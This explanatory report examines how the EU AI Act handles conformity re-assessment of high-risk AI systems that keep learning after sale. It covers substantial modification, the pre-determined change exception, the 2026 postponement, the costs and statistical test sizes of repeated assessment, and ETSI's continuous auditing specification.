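# Can automated re-assessment replace repeated conformity testing of AI systems that keep learning?

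## What does the law require when an AI system keeps learning after it is sold?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and leaves most systems with light duties or none. The European Commission's page *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk systems, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who may have a loan; remote biometric identification; and AI that serves as a safety part of a product, as in robot-assisted surgery.

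The organisation that develops such a system and puts it on the market is its provider; an organisation that then uses it, such as a bank or a hospital, is a deployer. Before the sale, the provider must show that the system meets the requirements, through a procedure that EU product law calls conformity assessment. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, explains that the AI Act follows the same pattern as the rules for toys, lifts and pressure equipment. The manufacturer demonstrates that the product meets the rules in force when it goes on the market, signs a declaration saying so and affixes the CE marking. This suits a lift because, apart from wear and repairs, it is still the same lift ten years later. An AI system may keep changing after it has passed, so the legislators had to decide which changes require a new assessment.

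### Locked, retrained and continually learning systems

Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the Act covers both systems that adapt during use and systems that do not.

A locked AI system does not change until its provider releases a new version. For example, a CV-sorting program that the provider trains once and then sells ranks the thousandth application by the same rule as the first.

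In periodic retraining, the model changes far more often, but still in steps. For example, a vendor may refit a credit-scoring model every three months on the latest repayment records. The model is locked between updates, and the vendor's staff can test each version before any bank receives it.

A continually learning system changes continuously rather than in steps. AESIA's running example, a smart insulin pump, would be such a system if its software kept adjusting its dosing rule based on the wearer's glucose readings. There would be no release to test, and after a month no two pumps would have exactly the same model.

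A locked system can also get worse without any change to its model, because the people it is used on or the conditions it is used in are now different. This form of drift does not by itself trigger a new assessment, because the re-assessment rule covers changes to the system. The law addresses it through monitoring, described below.

### Who carries out the assessment, and what it covers

Conformity assessment tests a system against Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. Article 8 is the general duty to comply. The others cover risk management (Article 9), the quality of training and test data (10), technical documentation (11), automatic logs (12), information for deployers (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Continued learning does not affect some of these matters, such as the instructions that come with the product, but it changes others. For instance, Article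 10 sets quality criteria for the data on which the provider trains the model, and in a continually learning system part of that data comes from users after the sale.

The Act contains two procedures for assessing conformity. Under Annex VI, called internal control, the provider does the whole assessment itself, with no outside party involved, in three steps that AESIA reprints. It first verifies that its quality management system, the set of written procedures by which it runs development and testing, complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, match that documentation.

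Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. It may require further evidence or tests, and it issues a certificate if it is satisfied. It then audits the provider periodically and may retest the system during an audit.

The procedure depends on the system's use. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas. For seven of them, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration, providers follow internal control. For the eighth, biometrics, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) or, where available, common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified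 body. Because the harmonised standards are late, providers may not have this choice in practice for some time. AI systems covered by product laws, such as those on medical devices, follow the procedure in the product law, with the AI requirements added.

Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the sensitive uses in Annex III. The provider can have it extended for further periods of the same length, each time after a re-assessment, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it earlier if the system stops meeting the requirements. The Act therefore requires periodic re-assessment only for systems with a certificate to renew. A provider of exam-scoring or CV-sorting software under internal control holds no certificate. After its first assessment, it must assess the system again only if the system changes in certain ways,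 so its duty to re-assess depends on how a change is classified.

### When a change counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after its sale or first use which is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and which either affects the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. On the most natural reading, a change must be unforeseen and also have one of these two effects. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how the definition works in practice.

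If the credit-scoring vendor corrects a spelling mistake on the results screen, the change was perhaps unforeseen but doesn't affect compliance. If it offers the same model to landlords for screening tenants, the intended purpose has changed and the system needs a new assessment. Refitting the model on new repayment records very probably affects accuracy, which is a legal requirement, so whether the system needs a new assessment depends on whether the vendor planned for the change.

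Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that has already been through conformity assessment "shall undergo a new conformity assessment procedure in the event of a substantial modification". This applies even if the provider doesn't intend to sell the modified version to anyone else and the current deployer simply keeps using it. A deployer that makes the modification itself becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrains a purchased diagnostic system on its own patients' data could be in this position.

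The law makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" them by the time of the first assessment and they form part of the technical documentation under Annex IV, point 2(f). The European Commission's text of the corresponding recital, *Recital 128*, adds that the changes must be "pre-determined by the provider and assessed at the moment of the conformity assessment", so whoever carries out the assessment has to examine them as well. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they are not binding.

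Point 2(f) requires the provider to write "a detailed description of pre-determined changes to the AI system and its performance" and to document the technical solutions it has adopted to keep the system in continuous compliance. This second requirement is where the Act comes closest to leaving room for automated re-assessment, meaning software that re-checks a changed system against fixed criteria without a person running the tests. Such software would be an obvious candidate for a technical solution, but the Act does not mention it, and point 2(f) neither requires nor rules out automation. Whether Article 14 on human oversight rules it out is a separate question.

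These provisions fit together less neatly than they might, and three difficulties bear on learning systems in particular.

The EU AI Act is unclear about the threshold. Article 3(23) requires that the change "affected" the system's compliance, while Recital 128 requires only that it "may affect" compliance. The recital's examples are a change of operating system or of software architecture, and both can leave the system's behaviour unchanged. The article prevails over the recital, but a cautious provider will notice the difference. It is also unclear whether "affected" means only "made worse". A model that becomes more accurate through learning no longer matches the evidence in its file, and neither does one that becomes less accurate, so on a literal reading an improvement could count too.

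Periodic retraining raises another question. The exception in Article 43(4) covers systems that "continue to learn", which Recital 128 describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A vendor whose engineers refit a model every quarter and release the result may fall outside those words, since nothing in the product adapts automatically. But the vendor may not need the exception. If it planned the quarterly refit in the initial assessment, the refit was "foreseen or planned" and so did not meet the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23). If that argument works for the vendor, it also works for the maker of the insulin pump, so it is unclear what the exception adds. Most plausibly it adds conditions, since a provider of a learning system must have fixed and documented the changes in advance, not just expected them. Point 2(f) applies to any high-risk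 system with pre-determined changes, so the vendor would be sensible to document its refits in the same way.

The last difficulty is who does the assessing. Under Annex VII, an independent notified body reviews the description of pre-determined changes and may reject it. The provider must later tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. Under internal control, the provider writes the description, assesses it, and later judges whether a given change fell within it. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, can disagree, but only afterwards. The exception for pre-determined changes is therefore most generous in sectors with the least outside scrutiny, such as hiring and education.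 The Act does not set criteria for deciding whether a change really was pre-determined.

### Duties that continue after sale

A provider that stays within the exception still has several legal duties for as long as the system is in use. Together, these duties produce most of the information that a re-assessment, automated or not, would need.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including events that help to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. The drafters evidently expected that a system might gradually undergo such a modification, and wanted a record of it. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for a system that learns slowly, and a provider that wants to compare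 this year's behaviour with that of the version that passed the assessment will have to keep logs for longer.

Under Article 17, the provider's quality management system must include procedures for managing modifications to the high-risk system. It must also set out the tests the provider will run before, during and after development, and how often. The provider chooses the frequency, so it could commit to testing every update or once a year.

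Article 15 is the only technical requirement with a rule specifically for systems that keep learning. All high-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Those that continue to learn must also be built to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, which the Act calls a feedback loop. In credit scoring, for example, a bank that lends only to applicants the model scores well never learns whether the others would have repaid. The bank's records therefore lack the evidence that would correct an early error against some group of applicants, and the error may become more entrenched each time the model learns from them. Ordinary accuracy figures can miss the error because the bank computes them from the same records.

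Post-market monitoring, under Article 72, is the broadest of the continuing duties. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether the system still complies. It must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation and therefore available for review at the initial assessment. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system in use and tell the provider of risks. If the provider concludes that the system no longer conforms, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately.

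The Act does not link these duties to the re-assessment rule. Monitoring must allow the provider to evaluate continuing compliance, but no article specifies how large a fall in accuracy is tolerable, how soon after a change the provider must check, or which finding makes a monitored change a substantial modification. Accuracy must be "appropriate", and the provider declares its level in the instructions for use. Later checks can at least measure accuracy against the declared figure, say 92%.

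### The new timetable and the missing guidelines

Almost none of this binds anyone yet. Providers were to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements. The reasons in its preamble are delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities and assessment bodies.

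| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies from the product sectors to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (the classification rules, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers). Article 43 is in Section 5 and has no new date. This makes little practical difference, because providers have no high-risk systems to assess until the classification rules apply.

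The Parliament and Council left Article 43(4) unchanged, including its rule on substantial modification and its exception for learning systems. They did replace Article 43(3), which governs AI in regulated products. Under the old wording, the notified body's checks under the AI Act centred on the technical documentation. Among other changes, the new wording adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system and, by reference to point 5 of Annex VII, continuing surveillance of that system. Where a notified body is involved, it will therefore examine the provider's procedures for managing modifications and return to check whether the provider follows them. For a system that changes weekly, this may be more useful than a close one-time review of the documentation.

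Two smaller amendments also affect learning systems. A new Annex XIV lists the types of AI for which a notified body can seek designation, with a separate code for "AI systems that learn from their environment". A body may assess only the types for which it is designated, so providers of these systems may have fewer assessors to choose from. The second amendment takes machinery out of the Act's direct reach. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must carry across include those on monitoring and quality management but not Article 43, so an industrial robot that keeps learning in a factory will not automatically benefit from the exception.

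The Act will apply to systems already on sale when the new dates arrive only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a substantial modification. An older system that learns never had an initial conformity assessment, so its provider had no occasion to pre-determine any changes, and it is not clear how the provider could claim the exception for such changes. The system's ordinary learning might therefore bring it under the Act.

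Guidance from the European Commission could settle several of these points. The Commission's consolidated text of *Article 96* requires it to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline, whereas its guidelines on how the Act fits with product legislation are due by 1 August 2027. In a notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised the guidelines on substantial modification "in the course of 2026".

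Other guidelines are further along. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a 167-page draft on which systems count as high-risk, which leaves providers' obligations for later. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the final guidelines on transparency, which concern chatbots and deep fakes, were published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November. On substantial modification, the Commission appears to have published no guidelines, even in draft, by early December 2026. A provider that wants to rely on the exception from December 2027 onward must for now base its description of pre-determined changes on the words of the statute, and risk the Commission, or eventually the Court of Justice, reading them more narrowly than the provider did.

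## Is it workable to repeat the full assessment after every change?

A provider that cannot rely on the exception for pre-determined changes needs a new conformity assessment each time its system's learning amounts to a substantial modification. People who favour automated checks argue that this is impossible for a system that changes many times a year, because an assessment takes many months, costs a lot of money and depends on a small number of organisations. They say the provider would have replaced each version by the time an assessor approved it.

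Some of these claims have much better evidence than others. Most of the figures come from medical devices, because notified bodies already assess AI there and report their workload.

### How often the systems change

Few AI systems learn while people are using them. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, report from interviews with experts that most systems cannot yet do so. Engineers instead retrain them on new data, and many organisations avoid even that because they fear it will make the system worse without anyone noticing. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, likewise writes that only a small subset of AI applications update their models during operation.

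For most high-risk systems, the provider decides how often the model changes. The credit-scoring vendor from the previous section refits its model four times a year but could refit it only once. The insulin pump is harder to assess because it has no releases. Its provider would have to take a snapshot of the model at intervals, say once a week, and treat each snapshot as a version. The weekly schedule in the calculations below therefore represents an unusually demanding system.

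### Time, money and assessors

The best figures on how long assessment takes come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). All 52 notified bodies under the EU's Medical Device Regulation responded, with data up to February 2026. Of the 39 that had issued a certificate covering both a manufacturer's quality management system and a product, 51% said this took 13 to 18 months and another 31% said 19 to 24 months. These times exclude the period before the contract is signed, which can add about two months. If a system changed every week, the version being assessed would be 56 to 78 versions out of date by the end of a 13-to-18-month assessment. In the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, 13 to 18 months was also the most common answer, at 48%.

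These durations overstate what a repeat assessment would take because they are for new certificates, where the assessor starts from nothing. Manufacturers also cause part of the delay by submitting incomplete files. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the files they receive are complete on arrival. The European Commission has now set upper limits. According to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, a consultancy's summary of Regulation (EU) 2026/977, a notified body has 30 days to review an application and sign the contract, 120 days for the quality management system audit, 90 for the technical documentation and 20 for the decision. One after another, these steps take up to 260 days. That is much shorter than 18 months but still far too slow for a system that changes every week, which would go through about 37 versions in that time.

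The cost is harder to estimate. According to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. Paying that for each of 52 weekly versions would cost €1.2 million to €2.1 million a year. A repeat should cost much less, though, because the estimate is for compliance as a whole rather than the assessor's fee, and a provider would not rebuild its risk management every week.

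*AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) is a small British interview study. In it, a research director at a medical-device company says that after a substantial change a regulator may ask for a clinical trial and make the company "file £510K" again, which takes up to a year and a half. He almost certainly meant the 510(k), the standard clearance procedure of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not a fee. The year and a half agrees well with the European surveys.

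The Austrian institute counted 53 notified bodies for medical devices and laboratory diagnostics together, up from 39 in spring 2023. Their total number of certificates under the Medical Device Regulation grew by about 5,800 in the year to February 2026, a rough figure because some bodies changed how they count. About 112 AI systems updated weekly would need as many decisions a year as all these bodies now make for every kind of medical device. Changes already make up much of their work. Of the 32,898 applications they have received since they began this work, 9,724 concerned changes to certificates they had already issued.

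Even so, competence seems to limit notified bodies more than staff hours do. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the bodies cut their own assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21% because manufacturers were submitting less work. New assessors need 12 to 18 months of training, so the bodies could not quickly reverse the cuts. When they gave reasons for refusing applications, they cited insufficient resources 30 times and a product outside the scope of their designation 156 times. Scope will matter even more for learning systems, which have their own designation code. To ease the start, the European Parliament and Council have allowed existing bodies from the product sectors to assess AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

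None of this applies to systems assessed under internal control, such as CV-sorting software. The provider needs only its own staff and test data to repeat the assessment, so the number of notified bodies does not affect whether it can do so every month. The argument from scarce assessors is therefore strongest for medical devices, other regulated products and biometrics, and barely applies to hiring, education and credit.

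### How quickly a result goes out of date

The study by Brecker and colleagues is the most detailed work on how changes in an AI system affect its assessment. The researchers held 25 interviews with 26 experts between August and November 2022. Fourteen of the experts had technical jobs in industry, such as machine-learning engineer or data scientist; four were assessors or auditors; and eight were academic researchers. The team coded 529 passages from the transcripts by theme and grouped the results by the stage of assessment they affect. They identified eight implications of "impermanence", their word for the way an AI system's behaviour changes over time, whether by accident, through updates or by design.

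| Stage | Implication for assessors | Example or reason in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | It is hard to tell desired changes from undesired ones | New training data can introduce bias that nobody notices |
| Testing | They can hardly foresee or test causes outside the system | A new substitute product changes what customers buy |
| Testing | Poor explainability hampers re-assessment after a change | A model may have come to rely on lighting conditions |
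| Issuing the result | Rare cases can invalidate the guarantee | A system that detects illness from how people walk failed on a rare disease |
| Issuing the result | Human bias can return as the system learns | Image recognition may improve for white people if it sees more of them |
| Issuing the result | A result carries over only partly to new regions or organisations | Extensions to new settings often failed, and developers went back to the old model |
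| Keeping it valid | Validity depends on users and surroundings as well as on the system | A three-year-old forecast of bread-roll sales is probably wrong today |
| Keeping it valid | Learning systems are meant to change, so surveillance must allow for it | Assessors do not know in advance what will trigger the learning |

The researchers conclude that no fixed validity period, such as three years, suits AI systems in general, and that assessors should set each system's period according to how fast its data and surroundings change. Because drift also affects locked systems, this conclusion weakens the case for repeating the assessment after every change as much as the case for doing it only once. An assessor who reassessed only after changes to the model would examine a trivial refit but skip a locked model whose users had changed completely.

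The study's evidence is limited. Its interviews date from 2022, before the AI Act was law, and nearly all the experts worked in Europe. The experts agreed that the problems exist, but nobody measured how common or how large they are. They also described the monitoring tools of that time as immature and, for some uses, too expensive, which may no longer be true.

Instacart, an online grocery service, used a model to suggest replacements for products that were out of stock. An assessment had found the model's predictions reliable, but their accuracy dropped suddenly from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed people's shopping. An assessment result can go out of date this quickly, though a pandemic is weak evidence of the usual speed.

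### How many test cases one update needs

Even if an assessor worked instantly and for free, each repeat assessment would still need test data. Suppose a provider sells a system that detects a disease with a sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) of 90%. The provider wants to show that an updated version's sensitivity is at most 2 percentage points lower. These 2 points are the non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss.

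Chance affects any test, so the provider must also choose how much error to accept. A common choice is a 2.5% chance of passing a version that really is 2 points worse, and an 80% chance (the test's "power") of passing one that really is as good as the old. In the standard formula, these choices enter as the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 0.02²

Unrounded values give 3,532 positive cases for each version. Weekly updates require about 184,000 positive cases a year, in addition to the 3,532 the provider used to test the old version. If one person in a hundred has the disease, the provider must collect and label data from about 353,000 people every week to find enough positive cases.

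Several assumptions produce this number:

- **Equal performance.** Both versions really do have a sensitivity of 90%. If the new one were in truth 1 point worse, which is still within the margin, the test would need about 14,700 positive cases per version to pass it equally often.
- **Fresh and separate cases.** Each version faces its own sample, which no earlier version has seen.
- **Known answers.** Doctors have established for every case whether the patient has the disease.
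- **One measure for one population.** The test covers neither false alarms nor differences between groups. To show the same for women and for men separately, the provider would need 3,532 positive cases of each.

Even a test of this size, at 80% power, would fail one in five equally good updates by chance, or about ten a year on a weekly schedule.

The assumption of separate samples inflates the figure the most. In a paired test, both versions run on the same cases, and only the cases on which they disagree reveal a difference. The share of positive cases on which they disagree then replaces the term 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 in the formula. Successive weekly versions of a model will usually agree on nearly every case. If they disagree on 4% of the positive cases, 785 cases are enough.

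| Largest acceptable loss | Separate samples, positive cases per version | Paired test, 4% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,128 | 3,140 |
| 2 points | 3,532 | 785 |
| 5 points | 566 | 126 |

The last figure in the table is optimistic, because the verdict would depend on about five disagreements and the formula is unreliable for numbers that small.

With paired tests on fresh data, the weekly schedule needs about 41,000 positive cases a year. A provider could cut this much further by running every version on one fixed set of labelled cases, so that each additional test needs only computing time. But errors build up when many versions are tested on the same cases, and the set becomes less representative as patients and equipment change. Halving the margin also quadruples the number of cases needed, and the AI Act does not specify what the margin should be.

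The calculation therefore supports a narrower claim than people usually draw from it. Almost no provider could show every week, on new and separate data, that a good model has not lost 2 points of sensitivity. A quarterly paired test would need about 3,100 positive cases a year, which a provider with access to hospital records might well be able to collect.

### Re-assessing only what has changed

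One reply to the burden argument is that assessors don't need to repeat the whole assessment. If a vendor refits a model, the model's instructions for use, logging software and screen design stay the same, so there is no reason to assess them again.

Medical-device law already has a rule on reporting changes much like the one in Annex VII of the AI Act. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that a notified body reviews only the change when it needs only to issue an addendum to the certificate. This keeps the paperwork in proportion to the change, but the notified body must still make a decision on each change.

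EU coordination groups for medical devices and AI have recommended that notified bodies leave changes the provider pre-determined under the AI Act out of reassessment. The recommendation is not binding, and Hogan Lovells expects some bodies to ignore it. Notified bodies tend to be strict, partly because European court rulings have increased their risk of liability if they miss something.

The experts in the KIT study raised a more basic objection, that assessors very often need to re-assess the entire system after each round of learning because they cannot otherwise tell how the new data have changed it. In ordinary software, a developer who changes the payment page knows that the search page is unaffected. A neural network has no such separate parts, so new examples from one hospital can change its answers for patients everywhere.

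English disease-screening services used software from the company in the British interviews at two different points in their workflow and got different rates of detected cases and false alarms. The software's performance depended on who looked at the images before and after it, so a test of the model alone would have missed the difference.

The reply and the objection are compatible if the documentation and the model's behaviour are considered separately. A refit usually leaves most of the documentation unaffected, so an assessor doesn't need to review that part again. But the refit can affect any of the model's outputs, so the performance test has to cover all the uses and groups in the original assessment. Partial re-assessment therefore greatly reduces the reading but needs almost as much test data as a full one.

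### Bundling the updates

A provider can also save up its changes and submit them together. With a separate test sample for each release, going from 52 releases a year to four reduces the number of positive cases needed from 184,000 to about 14,000, and a single yearly release needs 3,532. Crabtree and colleagues point out that many small changes, each harmless and permitted, may together amount to a substantial modification. Bundling also helps here, because comparing the yearly release with the assessed baseline, the version that originally passed, measures the sum of the changes directly.

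Bundling changes into quarterly releases delays them. Security patches cannot wait for the end of the quarter, so the provider needs a faster route for them and a rule about which changes may use it. If a bundle fails its test, the provider has to find out which change caused the failure, and the good changes are held up as well. Quarterly releases are also too frequent for current assessment queues. If an assessor needs 13 months, a provider that submits a release every quarter will have four more waiting when the first certificate arrives.

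Bundling is more drastic for a continually learning system, because the provider must stop the product from adapting by itself, collect the new data, check them and train on them in bulk. The system then becomes a periodically retrained one. Brecker and colleagues describe companies that do this and see it as one way assessment holds the technology back. How much is lost depends on the product. A credit model gains little from learning immediately what it could learn at the end of the month, but an insulin pump that adapts to its wearer only once a quarter loses most of the benefit of adapting.

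### Freezing the system

Providers can avoid repeating the assessment by locking the model beforehand and leaving it locked. This seems to be normal practice in medical devices. Crabtree and colleagues held about five hours of conversation with five people from three organisations, including a project manager at a device maker. She said that the machine learning that might currently win approval "has been trained and then 'cemented'". She explained that if the algorithm kept changing itself, nobody could check what it was doing or understand why its answers had changed.

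She was giving a company's account of what regulators accept, and the company itself had decided to stop the learning at a definite point. The former regulator said that the pace of regulation was "not ideal for continuous learning products", which is a weaker claim than that learning had to stop. The KIT interviews add some support, since experts there also observed that static systems often reach the market while self-learning ones do not.

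EU medical-device law requires software to be repeatable. Hogan Lovells notes that if this means producing identical outputs under identical conditions, no learning system can comply.

Aircraft and road vehicles fall outside the AI Act's re-assessment rule, and so outside its exception for learning systems. For aviation, the European Parliament and Council confirmed that the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules, without interfering with the sector's existing approval procedures. Whether an aircraft component may keep learning in flight therefore depends on aviation law and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. For cars, it depends on vehicle approval law, which draws on the regulations of UNECE, a United Nations body.

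Freezing also requires the manufacturer to know where its learning components are. The cyber-security expert in the British study described a braking system with 18 to 23 sensors, all augmented by machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off on it believed that the vehicle contained no machine learning.

For machinery, freezing a model may not even reduce the legal requirements. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets stricter requirements for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the term. Intertek applies it not only to systems that learn in use, but to any model that acquired its behaviour through training, even if its parameters have been fixed ever since. On this reading, a locked neural network that monitors a press for trapped hands counts as self-evolving. Intertek sells testing to companies that would need it under the wide reading, and it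 doesn't name the experts it relies on. Still, a manufacturer can't be sure that freezing its model will avoid the stricter rules.

Freezing a model has an advantage when something goes wrong. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) identifies four features of AI that make it hard for victims to prove what caused their injury: lack of causality (the system learns correlations, not causes), opacity, unpredictability, and self and continuous learning. Freezing removes only the last of these, but it also lets an expert examine the same version that did the harm.

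However, a system that does not adapt can also cause losses. Zillow, an American property company, bought houses at prices estimated by an algorithm, which did not adjust when the market changed and overvalued the houses. According to Brecker and colleagues, the company noticed late, lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business in November 2021. The experts in their study expected any locked system to get worse over time, slowly or suddenly, and said that companies often tolerate the decline as long as the system still makes money. The researchers find this acceptable for a machine that sorts tomatoes by colour, but not for lending or hiring.

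The Zillow and Instacart cases don't show how much harm freezing a model does. Measuring that would require comparing a locked version with an updated one on the same new data, and the study reports no such comparison in either case. An updated model might have failed too, since its recent training data would still have come mostly from before the shock. Neither product was a high-risk system under the AI Act, and both faced unusually sharp changes. Medical images probably change more slowly than grocery shopping did in March 2020, though a new scanner can alter them overnight.

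The Instacart figures do show that a large fall in accuracy is easy to detect. With the same error rates as before, about two dozen checked predictions from before the change and two dozen from after it would be enough to detect a drop from 93% to 61%. Ruling out a loss of 2 points takes thousands. A provider that has frozen its model can therefore watch for a collapse with little checking, as long as it learns soon enough whether the predictions were right. Small, slow losses take much more checking to find, and once the provider has found one, it has to change the model and have the new version assessed.

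## How does automated re-assessment work?

In automated re-assessment, people do most of their work before the system first changes. They decide what to measure, how to measure it and which result counts as a pass, and software then repeats the measurements whenever the system changes. *AuditMAI* (2024) traces the idea to financial auditing and lists the lack of automated methods among the obstacles to applying it to AI.

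The main published procedure is now ETSI's technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026). ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, abbreviates the method's name to CABCA. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that chairs the responsible working group, played a key role in writing the specification, according to the institute's page *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*.

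### From a legal requirement to a pass mark

The provider starts by listing every rule that applies to the system, a stage called scoping. For a CV-ranking system the list would include the AI Act, data protection and equality law, the company's own policies and perhaps promises to customers. Where two rules conflict, binding law takes priority, followed by harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy.

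The provider then turns each rule into something a program can measure. ETSI calls this operationalisation and illustrates it with a fictional company whose AI assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies:

- **Rule:** prevent readable personal data from appearing in outputs and logs, on the basis of data protection law and Article 15 of the AI Act.
- **Quality dimensions:** privacy and accountability.
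- **Requirement:** no readable personal data in answers or logs.
- **Metric and threshold:** the share of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data, at most 0.5%.
- **Measurement:** a weekly scan, repeated for each new version, that combines a model for recognising names with a search for the patterns of phone numbers and email addresses.

In the example's monthly report, the scan flags 0.3% of outputs and the system's status is "conformant". The company's requirement allowed no personal data, but the threshold allows one case in 200. The reason given is that detection tools raise false alarms, so a threshold of zero is often impractical. That is fair, but the software now tests a weaker rule than the one the company wrote. At 10,000 outputs a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 flagged items.

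Knoblauch (2023), one of the method's developers, acknowledged in the talk *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* that this translation can be subjective and that some aspects of quality cannot be measured.

The specification sets no thresholds for real systems. The provider must justify each one by the system's intended use and risk class, state how often the test runs and document how uncertain the result is. If the testing tool contains AI, the provider must include the tool's errors in that uncertainty. ETSI expects harmonised standards to supply many of the thresholds. But *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that, early in 2026, the Commission had yet to approve the sector-specific standards that providers need in practice. Until it does, providers largely set their own thresholds.

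A provider can also remove a risk from testing by accepting it. It must identify the risks under each quality dimension and either reduce or accept them, and an accepted risk is "not part of the assessment". A report with no failures therefore covers only the risks that the provider chose to test.

### The file that controls the checks

The provider records these decisions in a structured, human-readable file that also configures the testing software. Each entry gives the metric, the threshold, the data to use, how often to test, the team responsible and how long to keep the results.

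A program follows such a file literally, so small mistakes matter. The fictional support-ticket company sets its frequency as "weekly && on_deploy", meaning every week and whenever it releases a new version. In most programming languages, the double ampersand means that both conditions must hold. Software that read the entry that way would test only the versions released on the weekly test day.

Stakeholders approve the file before the first run and again only after "significant changes" to the system, its data or the applicable requirements. ETSI does not define a significant change or specify which stakeholders must take part, so if a company assesses itself, the stakeholders could all be its own staff.

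Some systems contain another company's product, such as a language model that reads the CVs. The file can then instruct the software to fetch the supplier's assessment results. The provider doesn't have to test a component it cannot inspect, but it depends on thresholds the supplier chose.

### Collecting and comparing the evidence

In each cycle, the software collects evidence from the system and its development, including logs, test results, training settings, the model's parameters, samples of data and incident reports. It can check some requirements from this evidence alone. For example, it can check that every ranking has a log entry by counting the entries. To check accuracy, it has to run the model on test cases.

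*Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes how automated re-assessment works for customer records. The provider sets a rule that 95% of the records must be complete and correctly formatted. When the system loads the records, it logs a warning for each one with missing information. The software then calculates the share of records without warnings and compares it with 95%. The check is objective and needs few resources, but a correctly formatted address passes even if the customer no longer lives there.

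The provider produces nearly all of this evidence and could alter it, so Knoblauch and Großmann propose that an outside auditor inspect the testing set-up once and then seal it. The auditor computes a digital fingerprint of the code and settings, a short value that changes if anyone edits them, and the auditor's system checks its own signature each time evidence arrives. If the provider changes the set-up, for example by adopting a new training method, the auditor must inspect it again. Routine retraining with the same code should leave the fingerprint intact. The seal shows that the agreed software ran, but not that the provider fed it representative data.

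The software then compares each measurement with its threshold and writes a report that links every result to its requirement and evidence. The system's status becomes compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. After a failure, the provider plans a correction, and the next cycle tests whether it worked.

### What starts a check

ETSI divides triggers for re-assessment into planned ones, such as scheduled reviews and system updates, and reactive ones, such as drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. An ad hoc check, which a change or a warning sign sets off, can therefore belong to either group. Testing must also run whenever the provider deploys a new model.

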